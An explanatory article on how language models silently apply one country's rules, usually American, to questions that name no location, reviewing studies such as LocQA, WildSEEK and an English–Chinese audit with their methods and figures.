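# Language models that silently apply one country's laws, codes and standards

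## What does it mean for a model to assume a country?

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask them about tax, rent, medicines, wiring and building work, and the right answer to many of these questions depends on where the person lives. People often don't say where they live, and a model can then answer for one country, usually the United States, without naming it.

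The answer to "When does the tax year end?" depends on the country. In the United States it ends on 31 December for most people, since most individual returns cover the calendar year, according to the IRS's *Accounting Periods*. In the United Kingdom it ends on 5 April, and the current tax year runs from 6 April 2026 to 5 April 2027, according to the British government's *Income Tax rates and Personal Allowances*. Australian returns cover 1 July to 30 June, according to myGov's *Tax time*. Someone in Leeds who relies on the American date will put January's income in the wrong tax year.

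The rules can also differ in more than a number, so changing the number in an answer for one place may not make it correct for another. In California, a landlord has 21 days after the tenant moves out to return the deposit or itemise the deductions, according to the California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California*. In England and Wales the limit is 10 days, counted from when landlord and tenant agree on the amount, according to the British government's guidance, *Tenancy deposit protection*. French law allows two months from the return of the keys, or one month if the flat's condition on leaving matches the record made on arrival, according to a government reply to a member of parliament on the Assemblée nationale's website.

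"Country" is a slightly loose word here, because a model can also assume the laws of a state such as California. A *jurisdiction* is a territory with its own binding rules, which may be a country, a state or province, or a bloc such as the European Union. Even "the United Kingdom" is sometimes too broad, because Scotland has its own income tax bands and deposit schemes. Some answers depend on the place but not on its law, such as the emergency number, the mains voltage or the date format. For these, the useful unit is the *locale*, a country or region together with its everyday facts.

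### Questions without a location

A *question without a location* is one that does not name a place but whose right answer depends on the place. "What is seven times eight?" is not such a question, because its answer is the same everywhere. Neither is "When does the tax year end in Australia?", because it names the country.

People often reveal which country they are in without naming it. When Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) graded chatbots' answers to real users' questions in *WildSEEK*, they had to decide which hints count. They accept a US state, an American tax form such as the W-2, or a programme such as Medicare as evidence that the user means the United States. Likewise, "NHS" or "Universal Credit" points to Britain. A dollar sign counts only if the user evidently means US dollars, which is sensible, since many countries have a dollar. If the question contains no such hint, they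 treat the jurisdiction as unknown.

The language of a question is a weak hint about which country's rules apply. French is an official language in 29 countries (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026, *Location Not Found*), and immigrants and international students often write in the language they find easiest, whatever country's rules they live under (Wang and Suresh, 2026, *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*). Models still respond to language, and questions in Chinese tend to get answers based on Chinese rules. This is one reason models don't always assume the United States.

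*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) separates ambiguous requests, where it is unclear which problem the person wants solved, from underspecified ones, where the problem is clear but a fact needed to solve it is missing. The tax-year question is underspecified, though researchers often call such questions "ambiguous", which can be misleading. It is clear what the person in Leeds wants to know, but rereading the question more carefully will not reveal that they are in Leeds, so the model has to get that fact from somewhere else or do without it.

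### Five possible responses

A model that receives a question without a location can respond in one of five ways. The sample wordings below are invented, but their dates are the official ones given above.

| Response | What it looks like for "When does the tax year end?" |
|---|---|
| Ask | "Which country are you in?" |
| Answer with a stated scope | "In the United States it ends on 31 December for most people. Other countries use other dates." |
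| Compare several countries | "31 December in the United States, 5 April in the United Kingdom, 30 June in Australia." |
| Answer in general terms | "A tax year is usually twelve months long, and its end date depends on the country." |
| Answer silently for one country | "The tax year ends on 31 December." |

The first response is a *clarifying question*, which the model asks the user before answering. A *stated scope* tells the user explicitly which jurisdiction an answer applies to. Only the response in the bottom row is a *silent default*, because it answers for one jurisdiction without saying which one, or that the answer differs elsewhere. The other four can still be poor answers. The general one gives the person in Leeds no date, and the comparison doesn't help someone in New Zealand. But none of them leads a reader to mistake a foreign rule for a local one. Which of them suits a given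 question depends largely on how much harm a wrong guess would do.

Many real answers don't fit the table neatly because they hint at a country, for example by mentioning the IRS, without stating which country they apply to. An American reader will recognise the name, but a recent immigrant to Canada may take it for the local tax office. Ceron and colleagues count such clues as signs of a US default. They do the same when an answer gives the American deposit insurance limit of $250,000 as though it applied everywhere. They excuse an answer if it says explicitly and prominently that the information is American, or if it tells the user to check the local rules. By this standard, a long answer in general terms can still contain a silent default in a single sentence.

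A model can also make a poor choice of country but state it openly. Mor-Lan and colleagues give the example of a model that was asked in French when "the constitution" was signed and replied that the United States Constitution was signed on 17 September 1787. The United States is an odd choice for a question in French, but the reply names the country, so the reader can see at once what went wrong.

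Not all published studies classify answers the same way, which affects how their figures should be read. Wang and Suresh label an answer "US" if it relies on American rules alone, whether or not it says so, so the label covers both the second and the last row of the table. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI research assistants, sorts responses by whether the assistant asked for the missing detail, stated an assumption and went on, or showed no sign of recognising that anything was missing. This scheme separates a stated scope from a silent default, but it has no group for comparisons or general answers.

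A model that silently applies one country's rules may have noticed that the question didn't name a country, even though its answer shows no sign of this. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) treats recognising that a question is incomplete and acting on that recognition as separate abilities, and tests each.

### Why a silent default is hard to notice

An answer that silently assumes a country can be wrong for the reader and still pass a fact-check. "The tax year ends on 31 December" is true in the United States, so a reader in another country who looks it up may well find an IRS page that confirms it. Most other errors are easier to catch. A search won't turn up an invented court case, and redoing a botched sum on a calculator gives a different answer.

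The reader also has to know that the answer depends on the country. A person who already knows that tax years differ between countries will ask which one the answer is about, but that person needed the least help. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* makes the general point that users are rarely in a position to know what the model lacks. Longer conversations make the problem worse because every later reply can build on the country the model assumed in its first. A user who asked about a tax year may end up with a filing deadline, a form and a list of deductions that are consistent with each other but all belong to another country.

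Specialists do catch such mistakes. Wang and Suresh cite a trade-press report from the 2026 tax season in which Canadian accountants described correcting AI-written guidance that had applied American tax rules to their clients. This evidence is anecdotal and covers only people who had an accountant.

A silent default sometimes goes unnoticed because the answer is correct. An American who asks when the tax year ends and reads "31 December" has the right date. The American answer can also be right for someone elsewhere. Mor-Lan and colleagues, for example, list 21 as the legal drinking age in both the United States and Indonesia. These answers are still silent defaults, since the definition concerns what an answer discloses, not whether it is correct. This matters for measuring harm, because a count of silent defaults includes correct answers that a count of wrong answers would leave out.

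### Selection errors and knowledge gaps

A model may give someone the wrong country's rule for two reasons. In a *selection error*, the model answers with another place's rule even though it can produce the local one under the right conditions. In a *knowledge gap*, the model cannot produce the local rule, even when the prompt names the country.

Selection errors also occur outside law. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green, which is correct there. The model had the Japanese fact but did not use it until the question named Japan. Veselovsky and colleagues call the difference between a model's performance with and without such a cue the "explicit–implicit localization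 gap".

If the tenant in Lyon tells the model that the flat is in France, and the model replies that the landlord has six weeks, the error is a knowledge gap, because the model gets the rule wrong even though it has the right country.

These examples suggest testing a model by naming the country and asking again. If the right answer now appears, the first mistake was a selection error. If it does not, a knowledge gap is the natural explanation, but a selection error can also persist after the country is named. Mor-Lan and colleagues ran this kind of test with prompts such as "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?", and they checked separately whether each wrong answer was the American one. That check is useful because a model that replied "the US dollar" would more likely be favoring American answers despite the instruction than be ignorant of the peso.

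The two faults need different remedies. Someone who gets a selection error needs to tell the model which country they mean, and for the pumpkin question one extra phrase was enough. Naming the country wouldn't help the tenant in Lyon, who has already done so and needs the model to have learned the French rule. The faults can also occur together. A person in a small country may get the American rule at first and, after naming the country, a wrong version of the local one.

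### How developers build, instruct and test a model

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the model processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. Meta used about 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for its Llama 3 model. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens so far, and training adjusts it to make the actual next token more probable. After the words "The tax year ends on", American and British texts continue differently. The model learns both continuations and learns which to favour based on the surrounding words. A mention of HMRC, the British tax authority, should make "5 April" more likely. Without such a hint, the model still assigns some date the highest probability, so it can assume a country without anyone writing a rule that tells it to.

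Pretraining produces a *base model*, which does little but continue text. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, as if the text were an exam paper. *Instruction tuning* then trains it to follow requests as an assistant. Developers show the model example requests with good replies, and they often have people compare replies so that the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This stage strongly influences the form of a reply, including whether it is a question about which country applies, a list covering several countries or an answer for just one. Some developers publish both the base model and the tuned one, so researchers can compare them to estimate what instruction tuning changed.

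A finished model also receives instructions when someone uses it, through a *system prompt*, which is text that the company running a chatbot places ahead of the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. It can set the tone, forbid topics or give the user's country. It can also push the model towards a single answer without mentioning any country, as in one that Wang and Suresh tested: "Give only one answer: state your single best response." Wang and Suresh note that a company offering its model over the internet may add further instructions that outsiders, including researchers, cannot see.

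*Retrieval* means fetching documents, such as a statute or a guideline, and placing them in the model's input before it answers, as a chatbot does when it searches the web. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for law. One of its cases is a 16-year-old who buys a paid online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's ratification, in California the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's consent, given before or after the purchase. The system first identifies the question's jurisdiction, then searches that jurisdiction's legal texts for passages that share important words with the question, and adds them to the model's input. Retrieval of this kind is an obvious remedy for a gap in the model's knowledge. But when a question doesn't indicate a location, the system has to guess the jurisdiction, and if it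 guesses wrong it will fetch genuine law from the wrong place.

Researchers who want to grade thousands of answers often use a *model judge*, a language model that grades other models' answers against a written rubric. Ceron and colleagues' rubric for US bias tells the judge to decide whether the question reveals a country, look for American agencies, dollar figures or legal concepts in the answer, check whether the answer says these are American, and then give a score of 1 or 0. Judges are fast and cheap, but their scores need checking against those of human graders. This is a particular concern here because a judge is itself a language model and may treat American rules as the default and fail to flag them. For that reason, Wang and Suresh avoided model judges and had all 2,520 answers in their study labelled by a bilingual person who did not know which model had written each one.

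## How often do models answer for the United States when no country is named?

Mor-Lan and colleagues asked 32 models questions that named no location. In the eleven languages other than English, the American answer appeared in half of the replies on average, about twice as often as overlap between countries' answers would explain. Ceron and colleagues graded three chatbots on questions that real people had typed in English, and about one answer in eleven silently assumed the United States. Neither figure directly measures how often a model silently applies American rules when the right answer depends on the place. The 50% includes many replies that openly mention the United States as one country among several, and the one in eleven is a share of all the questions, including many that have the same answer everywhere.

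### How LocQA works

Mor-Lan and colleagues, most of whom work at Google Research, presented their test, LocQA, at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2026. It consists of 44 questions, such as "What is the national emergency phone number?", "What is the retirement age?" and "How many paid vacation days are workers legally entitled to?" Bilingual annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and recorded the right answers for each country where the language has at least a million native speakers. Spanish has 20 such countries, English and French have seven each, and Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese have one each. A country with two such languages, such as Canada with English and French, appears twice. This gives 49 locales, or pairs of language and country, and 2,156 recorded answers (44 × 49). Each model got the 44 questions once in each language, or 528 in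 all.

The translators had to avoid words that would reveal the country. In Hebrew, for instance, they used a general word for "parliament" instead of "Knesset", which refers only to Israel's. The models received the question with no instructions, so the language was their only hint about the country. The models tested ranged from small open models to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.

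Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which of the recorded answers each reply offered as correct. Its instructions were to ignore an American answer that a reply mentioned only for contrast, as in "unlike in the US". Mor-Lan and colleagues checked 80 of its judgments by hand and agreed with 92% of them. They also repeated the grading with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and the two judges' US scores for the models correlated at 0.99, where 1 is the maximum. The counting therefore seems sound.

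### The US bias score

Because countries sometimes share an answer, as Indonesia and the United States do on the drinking age, Mor-Lan and colleagues subtract the share of American answers that such coincidences would produce:

$$\text{US bias score} = P_{\text{observed}} - P_{\text{expected}}$$

The observed share is the fraction of a model's 44 replies in a language that contain the American answer. The expected share depends only on the answer key. It is the fraction of the language's locales whose correct answer matches the American one, averaged over the 44 questions. For example, the US dollar is the national currency in at least 3 of the 20 Spanish-speaking locales (the United States, Ecuador and El Salvador), so the expected share for the currency question in Spanish is at least 15%.

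The overall score is the average of the scores for the eleven languages other than English, each weighted equally so that Spanish doesn't outweigh Japanese merely because it is spoken in more countries. Across all the models, the observed share was 50% and the expected share 26%, which gives an average score of 0.50 − 0.26 = 0.24. In a typical language, the American answer appeared in about 22 of the 44 replies, compared with about 11 expected by coincidence.

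The models differed a great deal. Falcon 3 scored about 0, so American answers appeared in its replies no more often than coincidence predicts. Grok 4 scored highest, at 0.42. With an expected share of 26%, that puts the American answer in roughly two thirds of its replies. The maximum score is about 0.74, which a model would get if every reply contained the American answer.

LocQA's main score leaves out English. An American answer to an English question is less surprising than one to a Hindi question, since the United States is the largest English-speaking country, but it still misleads the person in Leeds, and the score doesn't count that case. The score does include Spanish, although the United States is also one of the 20 Spanish locales. Wang and Suresh included both English and Chinese in their audit of seven models.

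### Mentioning the American answer and assuming it

The subtraction corrects for coincidence only when a model gives one answer per question. The expected share is what a model would reach if it picked one of the language's countries at random each time and gave only that country's answer. Many models list several countries instead, and a longer list is more likely to include the American answer.

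Suppose a question is asked in German, and the Swiss answer matches the American one while the German and Austrian answers differ. The expected share for this question is one third. A model that sets out the rule in all three countries counts as having given the American answer, so the question adds 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, to the total before averaging. Yet the reply never mentions the United States and would serve a reader in any of the three countries. The effect is stronger in Spanish because the United States is one of the 20 locales. A complete and correct comparison therefore always includes the American answer, and it raises the score exactly as much as an American answer that names no country.

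Mor-Lan and colleagues get around this problem by also sorting the replies by how the American answer entered them. The table gives each type's average share of replies and an example from their paper.

| Type | Share of replies | Example | Does the example silently assume the US? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion: the American answer alongside a correct local one | 17.5% | Asked in Korean for "my" international phone code, a model said it depends on location and listed Korea, the US and Canada, and Japan | No, it labels each code |
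| Selection: the option that matches the American one, out of several valid for the language | 8.7% | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, a model replied "911" | It is silent, but 911 is also Mexico's number |
| Erasure: the American answer in place of any local one | 6.5% | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, a model gave the date of the US Constitution | No, it names the United States |
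| Framing: an explanation by comparison with the US or English | 1.4% | Asked in Spanish how many forms verbs have, a model described Spanish and then English "as a comparison" | No |

These four types make up about 34% of replies. Most of the other American answers, roughly 16% of replies, are coincidences, such as the drinking age in Indonesia.

Intrusion is by far the most common type, and it mostly isn't a silent default. A reader in Seoul who sees three labelled phone codes will pick the right one. Mor-Lan and colleagues object that a reply to a Korean speaker doesn't need the American code, and that models keep choosing the United States as the extra example, which treats it as everyone's point of reference. That is a fair complaint about which countries' facts get space in a reply, but this list is arguably a good one, since the United States and Japan both have large Korean-speaking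 communities.

Silent American defaults must then come mainly from selection and erasure, which together make up about 15% of replies. Even that figure is probably too high, because the erasure group includes the reply about the constitution, which identifies its country. The group also includes the "911" reply, which is a silent default and wrong for a tourist in Spain, where the number is 112, but nothing in it shows that the default was the United States and not Mexico. But some intrusions may list several values without saying which countries they apply to, which would push the figure up. A fair reading of LocQA is that about a tenth of replies in languages other than English silently give an American answer that is wrong for at least some of that language's speakers. That is still a lot, but much less than 50%.

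Replies without a usable answer, by contrast, lower the US bias score. The judge found neither a local answer nor the American one in 18.2% of replies, because the model had refused, gone off topic or stayed general. This share ranged from 5% to 51% across models, and models that gave concrete answers more often tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.80). A model can therefore get a low score by failing to answer, not only by doing the right thing and asking which country the user means. When Mor-Lan and colleagues excluded these replies, the ranking of the models stayed similar but not identical (a rank correlation of 0.81).

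### Which subjects attract American answers

LocQA's score varies widely between subjects, as this breakdown for instruction-tuned models shows.

| Subject | Observed share | Expected share | US bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and country | 0.406 | 0.103 | 0.304 |
| Language | 0.688 | 0.455 | 0.233 |
| Holidays and calendar | 0.666 | 0.472 | 0.195 |
| Leisure and culture | 0.382 | 0.311 | 0.071 |
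| Law | 0.589 | 0.538 | 0.052 |

The "Law" results in LocQA are weak evidence that models rarely assume American law, because the category has only three questions, about fines for jaywalking, paid holiday and pepper spray. Two of these have yes-or-no answers, so countries will often agree by chance, and the American answer is correct for more than half of the locales. Several questions that most people would call legal are instead under "State and country", the group with the highest score. They include the drinking age, the minimum age for a driving licence, parental leave and whether drivers may turn right on a red light.

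The nine language questions have little to do with jurisdictions. They ask about things such as the longest word in the dictionary or the usual word order, and the "American" answer is the English one. A model that describes English verbs in reply to a question in Spanish has made an odd choice, but it hasn't applied a foreign rule. The exception is the question on the usual date format, which matters to someone filling in a form.

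### Favouritism between countries that share a language

The United States isn't the only country that models favour. For languages with several locales, Mor-Lan and colleagues also compute a *regional bias* for each one:

$$\text{regional bias} = \frac{\text{locale's share of the model's answers}}{\text{locale's share of the answer key}}$$

A value above 1 means answers valid for that place turn up more often than they should, and a value below 1 means they turn up less often. As before, an answer counts towards every country where it is correct, so "peso" counts for several countries.

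In Spanish, the models over-represented Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo. This part of the study does include English, where the models favoured the United States over South Africa, New Zealand and Australia. That is the most relevant result in LocQA for English speakers in countries like New Zealand and South Africa, although it doesn't show how often a model gave the American answer without saying so.

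Locales with more speakers of the language tend to have a higher regional bias. The relation is logarithmic, and each tenfold increase in speakers goes with an increase of about 0.19 in the bias. This curve accounts for 41% of the variation between locales, against 14% for a straight line. Mor-Lan and colleagues call the models "demographic probability engines", which is a strong phrase for a relation that leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. Western countries such as Spain and France also do well in their results, alongside the most populous ones, so something other than the number of speakers probably matters too, perhaps the amount of text a country publishes.

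The two kinds of favouritism don't always occur together. Questions on leisure and culture, such as whether the national football team has ever won the World Cup, had a low US bias score of 0.07 but by far the largest regional distortion. The models mostly avoided the American answer to these questions but gave the answer for a large country that speaks the language, which is little help to a Bolivian if that country is Argentina.

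### Base models and instruction-tuned models

About a dozen of the open models in LocQA came in two versions, base and instruction-tuned, so Mor-Lan and colleagues could estimate what the tuning changed. They first showed both versions three worked examples so that the base models weren't penalised for answering in the wrong format. The examples asked for the sum of 2 and 2, the largest ocean and the planet closest to the Sun, which have the same answers in every country.

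The tuned version had a higher US bias score than its base model in every model family. Larger models also scored higher than smaller ones, with or without tuning. Regional bias mostly showed the opposite pattern, and the tuned models spread their answers more evenly across countries that share a language.

Both results seem to stem from tuned models giving more answers per question. A base model tends to name one country, while its tuned version tends to list several, including the United States. Models whose number of answers rose more with tuning also had larger rises in US bias score (correlation 0.95). The correlation with the fall in regional bias was much weaker (0.47) and, with so few models, could be due to chance.

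Mor-Lan and colleagues call the rise in US bias a "cultural alignment tax", a drawback of making models more helpful. The term implies that users are worse off, but these figures don't show that. If a model gives only a French date before tuning and lists French, Belgian and American dates afterward, its US bias score rises, but it is less likely to mislead a Belgian. Finding out whether tuning makes *silent* American answers more or less common would require comparing selection and erasure before and after tuning.

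### When the prompt names the country

Mor-Lan and colleagues also ran the test with the country named in the prompt and calculated the share of each model's wrong answers that matched the American answer. This share tended to be larger in more accurate models, with a correlation of 0.49 across all models and 0.64 among those that got more than 70% of the answers right.

Even if a larger share of a better model's errors are American, it can give fewer American answers once it knows the country, because it makes fewer errors overall. Suppose a weaker model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong and 20% of those errors are American, which makes 6. If a stronger model gets 10 wrong and 40% of those are American, that makes 4. The judge in this experiment also recorded an American answer when a reply mentioned it only for comparison, so some of the errors may not be substitutions.

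The result suggests that some of the strong models' remaining errors are selection errors, since guesses made in ignorance would probably be more scattered. Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that making models larger and more capable won't by itself remove the preference for American answers.

### Real questions in English

LocQA's questions are short, and researchers chose them because the answers differ between countries. For the WildSEEK test, Ceron and colleagues used the messier questions that people put to chatbots themselves. They took these from four collections of conversations recorded between 2023 and 2025, and kept only those in English. Among more than 1.8 million prompts, about 40% were requests for information, and of these about 9% concerned health, 7% money and work, and 2% law. For the test, people labelled 3,077 questions by hand, nearly all in fields where a bad answer can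 do harm. Of these, 888 were about money and work, 760 about health and 247 about law, and the rest dealt mainly with morals and religion, personal safety, and politics.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 each answered every question with and without web search, and GPT-5.4-mini graded the answers. Under the rubric for US bias, an answer fails only if the question gives no sign of a country and the answer uses an American default without flagging it. The rubric lists American agencies, dollar limits, licences, fire-safety standards and employment concepts such as "at-will" employment, under which an employer can usually dismiss someone without giving a reason. Content that is the same everywhere, as in biology or mathematics, passes. This test comes close to the definition of a silent default, and it is much stricter than LocQA's about what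 counts as one.

One of the published examples is the question "Do government agencies hire appraisal trainees?" The answer was yes, and it listed the IRS, the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Army Corps of Engineers, state and county offices, and the US government's jobs website. It did not identify these as American, and none of them would help a trainee valuer in Manchester.

Over the three models together, 9.13% of answers failed without web search and 13.13% failed with it. (The running text of the paper gives a range for its worst criteria that starts at 10.52%, which doesn't match its own table of results.) The models differed more from each other than these averages suggest:

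| Model | Factual questions, no search | Factual questions, with search | Analytical questions, no search | Analytical questions, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2% | 9.1% | 13.4% | 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% | 21.0% | 9.5% | 20.6% |

Whether a question was factual or analytical (asking for advice, comparison or judgement) made no significant difference to US bias. On most of the other faults that Ceron and colleagues tested, such as giving risky advice without a warning, models did worse on analytical questions. Meta's Llama 3.3, an older open model, failed on 12.0% of factual and 10.2% of analytical questions without search, within the range of the other three models.

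### What the 9% is a percentage of

The failure rate covers all 3,077 questions, whether or not their answers depend on the place. This can be checked from the published figures. Without search, the rate was 9.91% for the 1,162 factual questions and 8.66% for the 1,915 analytical ones. Weighted by the number of questions, these average 9.13%, which matches the published total.

Many of those questions were unlikely to produce a failure. WildSEEK includes "Foods high in protein", "Christianity and Transcendence" and "How do I establish boundaries?", which a model could sensibly answer in much the same way for any country. It also includes questions that name a country, such as one about sports betting in the United States, where the user wants American content. These questions increase the denominator but almost never add failures, so the rate among questions without a location must be higher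 than 9%.

How much higher the rate is depends on how many such questions there are, which Ceron and colleagues don't report. If half of the 3,077 questions depended on the place without naming it, the failure rate among them would be about 18%, and if a third did, about 27%. These shares are illustrations, but they show that the fault could be quite common among such questions even though the overall rate is 9%.

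Some of the people who typed these questions were presumably American, so some of the failures did no harm. Ceron and colleagues say that their data mostly reflect people in rich Western countries, but the questions are anonymous, so nobody can tell which of those countries each person lived in.

### The effect of web search

Web search lowered the failure rate only for Gemini, by about 4 to 5 percentage points, even though it gives a model access to every country's official pages. Claude's rate roughly doubled. GPT-5.4's rose on both types of question and more than tripled on the analytical ones.

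The paper marks the changes for GPT-5.4 and Claude as "not significant" because Ceron and colleagues tested only whether search *reduced* the failure rate, which it didn't for these two models. They didn't test for an increase, so the label doesn't rule one out. With well over a thousand questions of each type, a jump from about 10% to about 21% is far too large to be sampling error.

The paper doesn't explain the rise. A likely reason is that an English search that names no country returns many American pages, and the model carries their agencies and dollar amounts into its answer. Looking at more websites doesn't seem to prevent this. On factual questions, Claude retrieved pages from 5,844 different sites and GPT-5.4 from 802, yet Claude had the higher US bias.

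### How far to trust the judge

Ceron and colleagues checked their judge against human labels on 222 answers and reported a precision of 0.87 (the share of the judge's verdicts that were right) and a recall of 0.75 (the share of the humans' verdicts it found). Both figures cover all the faults in the study together. In the appendix, however, they belong to a different judge, Qwen3.6-27B, while GPT-5.4-mini has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.84. On US bias alone, the judge's precision was 0.72 and its recall 0.82, based on just 31 answers. The 9% is therefore uncertain even before any correction for the judge's mistakes.

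Two of the researchers labelled the answers independently, and they also found it hard to agree on US bias. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.28 at first and 0.40 after they discussed their differences, the lowest of all the faults at both stages. Another of the published examples suggests why. A user asked for the easiest way to make the most money, and the answer proposed selling things on eBay and Craigslist or working for DoorDash, Uber or TaskRabbit. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that answer shows US bias, because several of these firms are mainly American, but no law or official body is involved and a reader elsewhere would easily think of a local equivalent.

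### Why 0.24 and 9% don't belong on one scale

The two studies count replies differently. LocQA records the Korean reply about phone codes as US bias because the list includes the American code, but WildSEEK's rubric would pass it because the reply says which country each code belongs to. The reply about appraisal trainees fails in WildSEEK, but LocQA's score would not have included it because the question was in English.

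The denominators differ as well. Nearly every LocQA question has an answer that varies with the place or the language, so almost any reply could reveal a preference, while many replies in WildSEEK could not. LocQA also subtracts coincidences, and WildSEEK doesn't. The difference between 0.24 and 9% therefore doesn't show that the problem is worse in other languages than in English, or that it shrank between the older models in LocQA and the newer ones in WildSEEK. Settling either point would require putting the same questions to both sets of models and grading the replies by the same rule.

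### Later evidence from social norms

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, October 2026) found a similar default in questions about manners and customs. The researchers built 9,261 everyday situations from published profiles of 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the model has to say what the host should do. In Indonesia, according to the country's profile, the host should put it aside and open it later. The researchers gave each situation to three open models with and without naming the country, and two model judges compared the free-text advice with the documented custom.

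When no country was named, the advice fitted the customs of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States better than those of the other 70 countries, by 22 to 26 percentage points depending on the model. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 7 and 9 points, almost entirely by improving the advice for the other 70. Most of the gap therefore came from selection errors, since the models could produce the local custom once told where the party was. The rest may reflect gaps in the models' information about local customs.

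Arif and colleagues also measured how much naming a country in the prompt changed a model's internal state, the long list of numbers that represents the question just before the model starts its answer. Naming the United States changed it least in all three models, including Qwen 3.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba, as one would expect if the models were already treating the question as American. Answers also improved more for countries whose names changed the state more.

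Naming the country raised the models' scores by 6 to 11 points when they chose between two options, and by 15 to 23 points when they wrote advice freely, as a chatbot does. A multiple-choice test would have greatly understated how much the models depend in ordinary use on being told the country.

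## Does the language of the question decide whose rules apply?

The language of the question strongly affects whose rules a model applies, but doesn't fully determine it. Wang and Suresh, of Brown University, asked seven models about the same 60 legal and administrative topics in English and in Chinese, without naming a country. With no further instructions, the models relied on Chinese rules alone in 51% of replies to Chinese prompts, and on American rules alone in 24% of replies to English ones. Most of the remaining replies compared several countries or stayed general.

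The figures in the paper's abstract are higher, at 74.5% American rules for questions in English and 53.3% Chinese rules for questions in Chinese. They come from a version of the experiment in which the researchers told the models to give only one answer. That version shows which country a model picks when it has to choose, but not much about how often it would pick one without that instruction.

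### Sixty topics in two languages

The topics cover much of people's dealings with government, from income tax and the minimum wage to food inspections. Wang and Suresh chose them by going through existing collections of legal questions and international documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They wrote each topic in their own words as a short noun phrase, such as "Tax filing and payment procedures" or "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", and left out the names of countries, statutes and agencies. A bilingual researcher produced the English and Chinese versions and checked that each pair meant the same thing.

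Four of the models came from American companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). Several are small, cheap models and not the best their makers offer. Each model received every topic in both languages under three conditions. The researchers added no system prompt in the first, used one to ask for a direct and concise answer from "a helpful assistant" in the second, and used one to demand a single best response in the third. That makes 2,520 replies (60 topics × 7 models × 2 languages × 3 conditions).

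The annotator labelled each reply by whose rules it mainly used: those of the United States, China, another single jurisdiction, several jurisdictions, or none because the reply kept to general principles. A sixth label covered refusals and off-topic replies, but there was no label for clarifying questions. The first five labels account for all the replies in every condition, apart from rounding, so either the models almost never replied with just "Which country are you in?" or the annotator counted such replies as general. The audit therefore can't show how often models ask for clarification.

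### Results with no added prompt

Wang and Suresh publish separate percentages for the American and Chinese models. A combined figure for all seven has to give the American group more weight, because each model produced 60 replies in each language, for a total of 240 from the four American models and 180 from the three Chinese ones.

For English prompts, 29.2% of the American models' replies and 16.1% of the Chinese models' replies used American rules alone. That is 70 and 29 replies:

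$$\frac{70 + 29}{240 + 180} = \frac{99}{420} \approx 23.6\%$$

For Chinese prompts, 42.9% of the American models' replies and 61.7% of the Chinese models' replies used Chinese rules alone, or 103 and 111 replies:

$$\frac{103 + 111}{240 + 180} = \frac{214}{420} \approx 51.0\%$$

The same method reproduces the two figures in the abstract, and it gives the rest of this table.

| Rules used in the reply | English, no added prompt | Chinese, no added prompt | English, one answer demanded | Chinese, one answer demanded |
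|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States only | 23.6% | 1.0% | 74.5% | 2.4% |
| China only | 3.6% | 51.0% | 0.7% | 53.3% |
| Another single jurisdiction | 1.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 1.0% |
| Several jurisdictions | 46.2% | 12.4% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| General principles | 25.5% | 35.5% | 8.3% | 42.9% |

By default, the models handled the English prompts fairly well. Nearly half of the replies compared countries, and another quarter stayed general. In Chinese, comparisons were much rarer, and half of the replies assumed China. The models therefore assumed Chinese rules in Chinese about twice as often as they assumed American rules in English, the reverse of what the abstract's figures suggest.

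The label "US" includes replies that state their scope, so the share of English replies that silently applied American rules is probably below 23.6%. The same caution applies to the 51%.

Assuming China for a question in Chinese is also more likely to be right than assuming the United States for a question in English. Most people who write Chinese live in mainland China, while English speakers are spread over many countries with their own tax and employment law. A model can therefore default to one country more often in Chinese than in English and still mislead a smaller share of users, although users outside the assumed country get no warning in either language.

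### The effect of demanding one answer

Asking for a direct and concise answer changed little. With that instruction, 25.2% of the English replies applied American rules and 45.2% of the Chinese replies applied Chinese rules. Brevity alone evidently doesn't make a model choose one country's rules, since it can be brief by staying general, and general replies to English prompts became more common.

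Asking for a single answer had a much larger effect in English. Comparisons almost disappeared, and the share of replies using only American rules tripled. This matters to companies that build chatbots because an instruction to give one clear answer, which may seem to affect only style, also removes the comparisons that would have alerted a reader in Leeds or Toronto that the rules differ by country.

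Another 16% of the English replies in this condition used the rules of some other single place, such as the United Kingdom, the European Union or India. The paper doesn't report which topics these replies were about. Some of the topics have no obvious American answer. The United States doesn't levy value-added tax, for example.

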